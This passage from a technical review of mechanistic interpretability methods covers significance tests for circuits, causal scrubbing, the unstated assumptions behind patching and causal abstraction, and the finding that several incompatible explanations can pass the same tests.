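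Asiaee tried both versions on circuits for the task with Mary and John. The score was the share of the lost margin recovered by restoring a circuit's activations. For a circuit of 13 heads, the betting method needed 102 prompts to confirm an average score above 0.90, while the simpler interval needed 1,875. But the betting method also confirmed an average above 0.90 for a circuit of just three heads, after 110 prompts, so recovery can be high even when most of the known circuit is left out.

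The score also clips values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. If restoring a circuit brings back the whole margin on 90% of prompts but gives a score of −1 on the rest, the true average is 0.8 and the clipped average is 0.9. Someone studying errors would most want to examine the prompts that scored −1.

Weighting the results lets researchers test suspected failures more often without biasing the average. If one kind of intervention makes up 10% of the stated population but 50% of the tests, each of its results gets a weight of 0.2. The average still depends on the chosen population of interventions. For example, a simplified version of one image classifier agreed with the original in 99.0% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 68.9% when the chance was 50%.

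### Testing a whole circuit

Significance tests can also apply to a complete circuit. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideals into tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often, within 10 percentage points of half the time.
- **Independence:** once the researcher removes the circuit, the scores of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's.
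- **Minimality:** removing any connection should matter more than removing most connections on random paths added to the circuit. Because this means testing many connections, they apply the Bonferroni correction.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Copying earlier text | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
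| Choosing between Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The last two circuits come from GPT-2 small, and the two above them come from much smaller networks. Removing about 20% of the connections from the circuit for names, and about half from the circuit for years, barely changed how well each matched the model. But these circuits are far from arbitrary, because both matched the model better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections.

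The equivalence test does not account for the size of the differences between the circuit's scores and the model's. A circuit that always scores 0.01 below the model fails, while one with large errors in both directions can pass. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests unless there is enough evidence against it, so passing is easier with a small dataset. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real difference.

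For research on errors, the choice of prompts matters more than any of this. Suppose a model gets 95% of prompts right and a proposed circuit gets every prompt right. The two agree on 95% of prompts, yet the circuit reproduces none of the model's errors. Researchers should therefore test agreement separately on the prompts the model gets wrong.

Causal scrubbing, which researchers at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a more detailed explanation that states which components matter and which facts about the input each one depends on. The researcher replaces each component's activity with its activity on another input that shares those facts. If the explanation is right, this should not worsen the network's performance.

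For "The keys to the cabinet", one explanation might be that one head carries the subject's number, another carries the nearest noun's number, and nothing else matters. To test this, the researcher would replace the first head's output with its output on a random sentence with a plural subject, the second head's with its output on a random sentence with a singular nearest noun, and all other activity with activity from arbitrary sentences. If the average loss is 0.5 for the intact model, 0.9 after scrubbing and 2.5 when all activity comes from arbitrary sentences, the explanation accounts for (2.5 − 0.9)/(2.5 − 0.5), or 80%, of the model's performance.

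To test an explanation of errors with causal scrubbing, the researcher should compare error rates for each kind of sentence as well as the average loss. If the intact model wrongly writes "is" in 30% of sentences of one kind and the scrubbed model does so in 5%, the explanation fails to account for most of those errors, even if the average loss hardly changes. Causal scrubbing can also pass vague explanations. An explanation that says every component depends on the whole input passes automatically, because it allows no activations to be replaced.

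### Assumptions that more data cannot test

Asiaee separates estimating an effect from identifying what it means. A narrow interval gives a precise estimate of how much an intervention changes the answer, but concluding that the change reveals what normally causes the answer requires further assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers rarely state these assumptions, and they list the main ones for each method. Causal abstraction, in the third row, means matching a network's internal states to the variables of a proposed algorithm, as DAS does.

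| Method | Assumptions | What the usual result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The chosen components include every causal path, the patch opens no dormant path, and the score captures the behaviour | The effect may pass through a dormant or parallel path |
| Sparse autoencoders | The features are the network's own, cannot be split further, stand for one concept each and cover everything relevant | A feature can affect the output without being a basic unit of the network |
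| Causal abstraction | The match survives interventions, and the search has found a real match | The search itself may have produced the high score |
| Probing with ablation | The information sits in a few neurons or directions, the ablation removes all of it, and the behaviour reflects the concept | No effect may mean that the information is spread out |

Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers. Six discussed some of these assumptions, but none of the ten had a section on them or a test that could have refuted one. Five papers used a score such as faithfulness in place of an argument for the assumptions, and three more did so in part. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person classified them, so the counts don't show how common the problem is.

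A further audit of 30 papers adds little because the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details. They again found no section on assumptions, but that material would not normally show whether a paper had one. They also agreed poorly on how far each paper disclosed its assumptions (κ = 0.26). Lin and Liu see this as a sign that papers are unclear, but it could equally mean that abstracts are too short to judge disclosure from.

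Regardless of these counts, Lin and Liu recommend that authors who make a causal claim list its assumptions, test at least one, and say what would remain of the claim if that assumption failed. For instance, someone who claims that an attention head causes carry errors because ablating it corrects them should state the assumption that the ablation did not activate a dormant path. In response to the objection that such lists would become a formality, Lin and Liu ask reviewers to look for real tests. To those who regard interpretability as engineering, they reply that authors can avoid the requirement by not making causal claims.

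### Several explanations that pass the same tests

More than one explanation may get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network on exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An algorithm can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both methods give the same answers, but their intermediate steps differ.

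The network had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough to check every possible circuit. The researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. These circuits had an average of 536 consistent readings each as logic gates. The researchers also tried to match two candidate algorithms to the network's internal states. Both had matches that passed every swap test, 159 in total. As the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000.

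The totals overstate the number of serious competing explanations, because a circuit is counted again if it has one unnecessary connection. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so it rules out few explanations. Networks trained on several logic tasks at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four tasks. But two incompatible algorithms passed the same strict test, and choosing the circuit with the fewest connections still left more than one explanation.

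Méloux and colleagues mention a pragmatic reply, that an explanation only needs to predict and control behaviour. For errors, this works if the rival explanations give the same predictions for every input and intervention that matters, but often they don't. When a model adds numbers, for example, noise and limited lookahead both explain why errors cluster near a carry, but they give different predictions for 240 + 160. Finding such an input can do more to distinguish the explanations than another thousand prompts for which their predictions are the same.

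Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that under fairly weak conditions any network can be matched to any algorithm if the learned map between them can be arbitrarily complex. One condition is that different inputs produce different activations, which lets a sufficiently flexible map identify the input from its activation. The map can then calculate the algorithm's variables, change one, and convert the result into an activation that gives the desired answer, so the map itself does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

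Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on the task with Mary and John, where they perfectly matched an algorithm to language models with random, untrained weights. Restricting the map to linear functions prevents this construction, but it could also miss information that a network stores non-linearly. They know of no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. They found that simpler maps were enough as training progressed, so the complexity needed may indicate how much of the algorithm the network has learned.

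The theorem affects trained interventions, including the learned carry swap in Olmo, but not plain ablation, which involves no learned map. Restricting the map to be linear does not fully protect these interventions, since DAS found an effective direction even in an MLP layer with random weights. Researchers can measure the problem by running the same search on an untrained copy of the network, where any success must come from the search.
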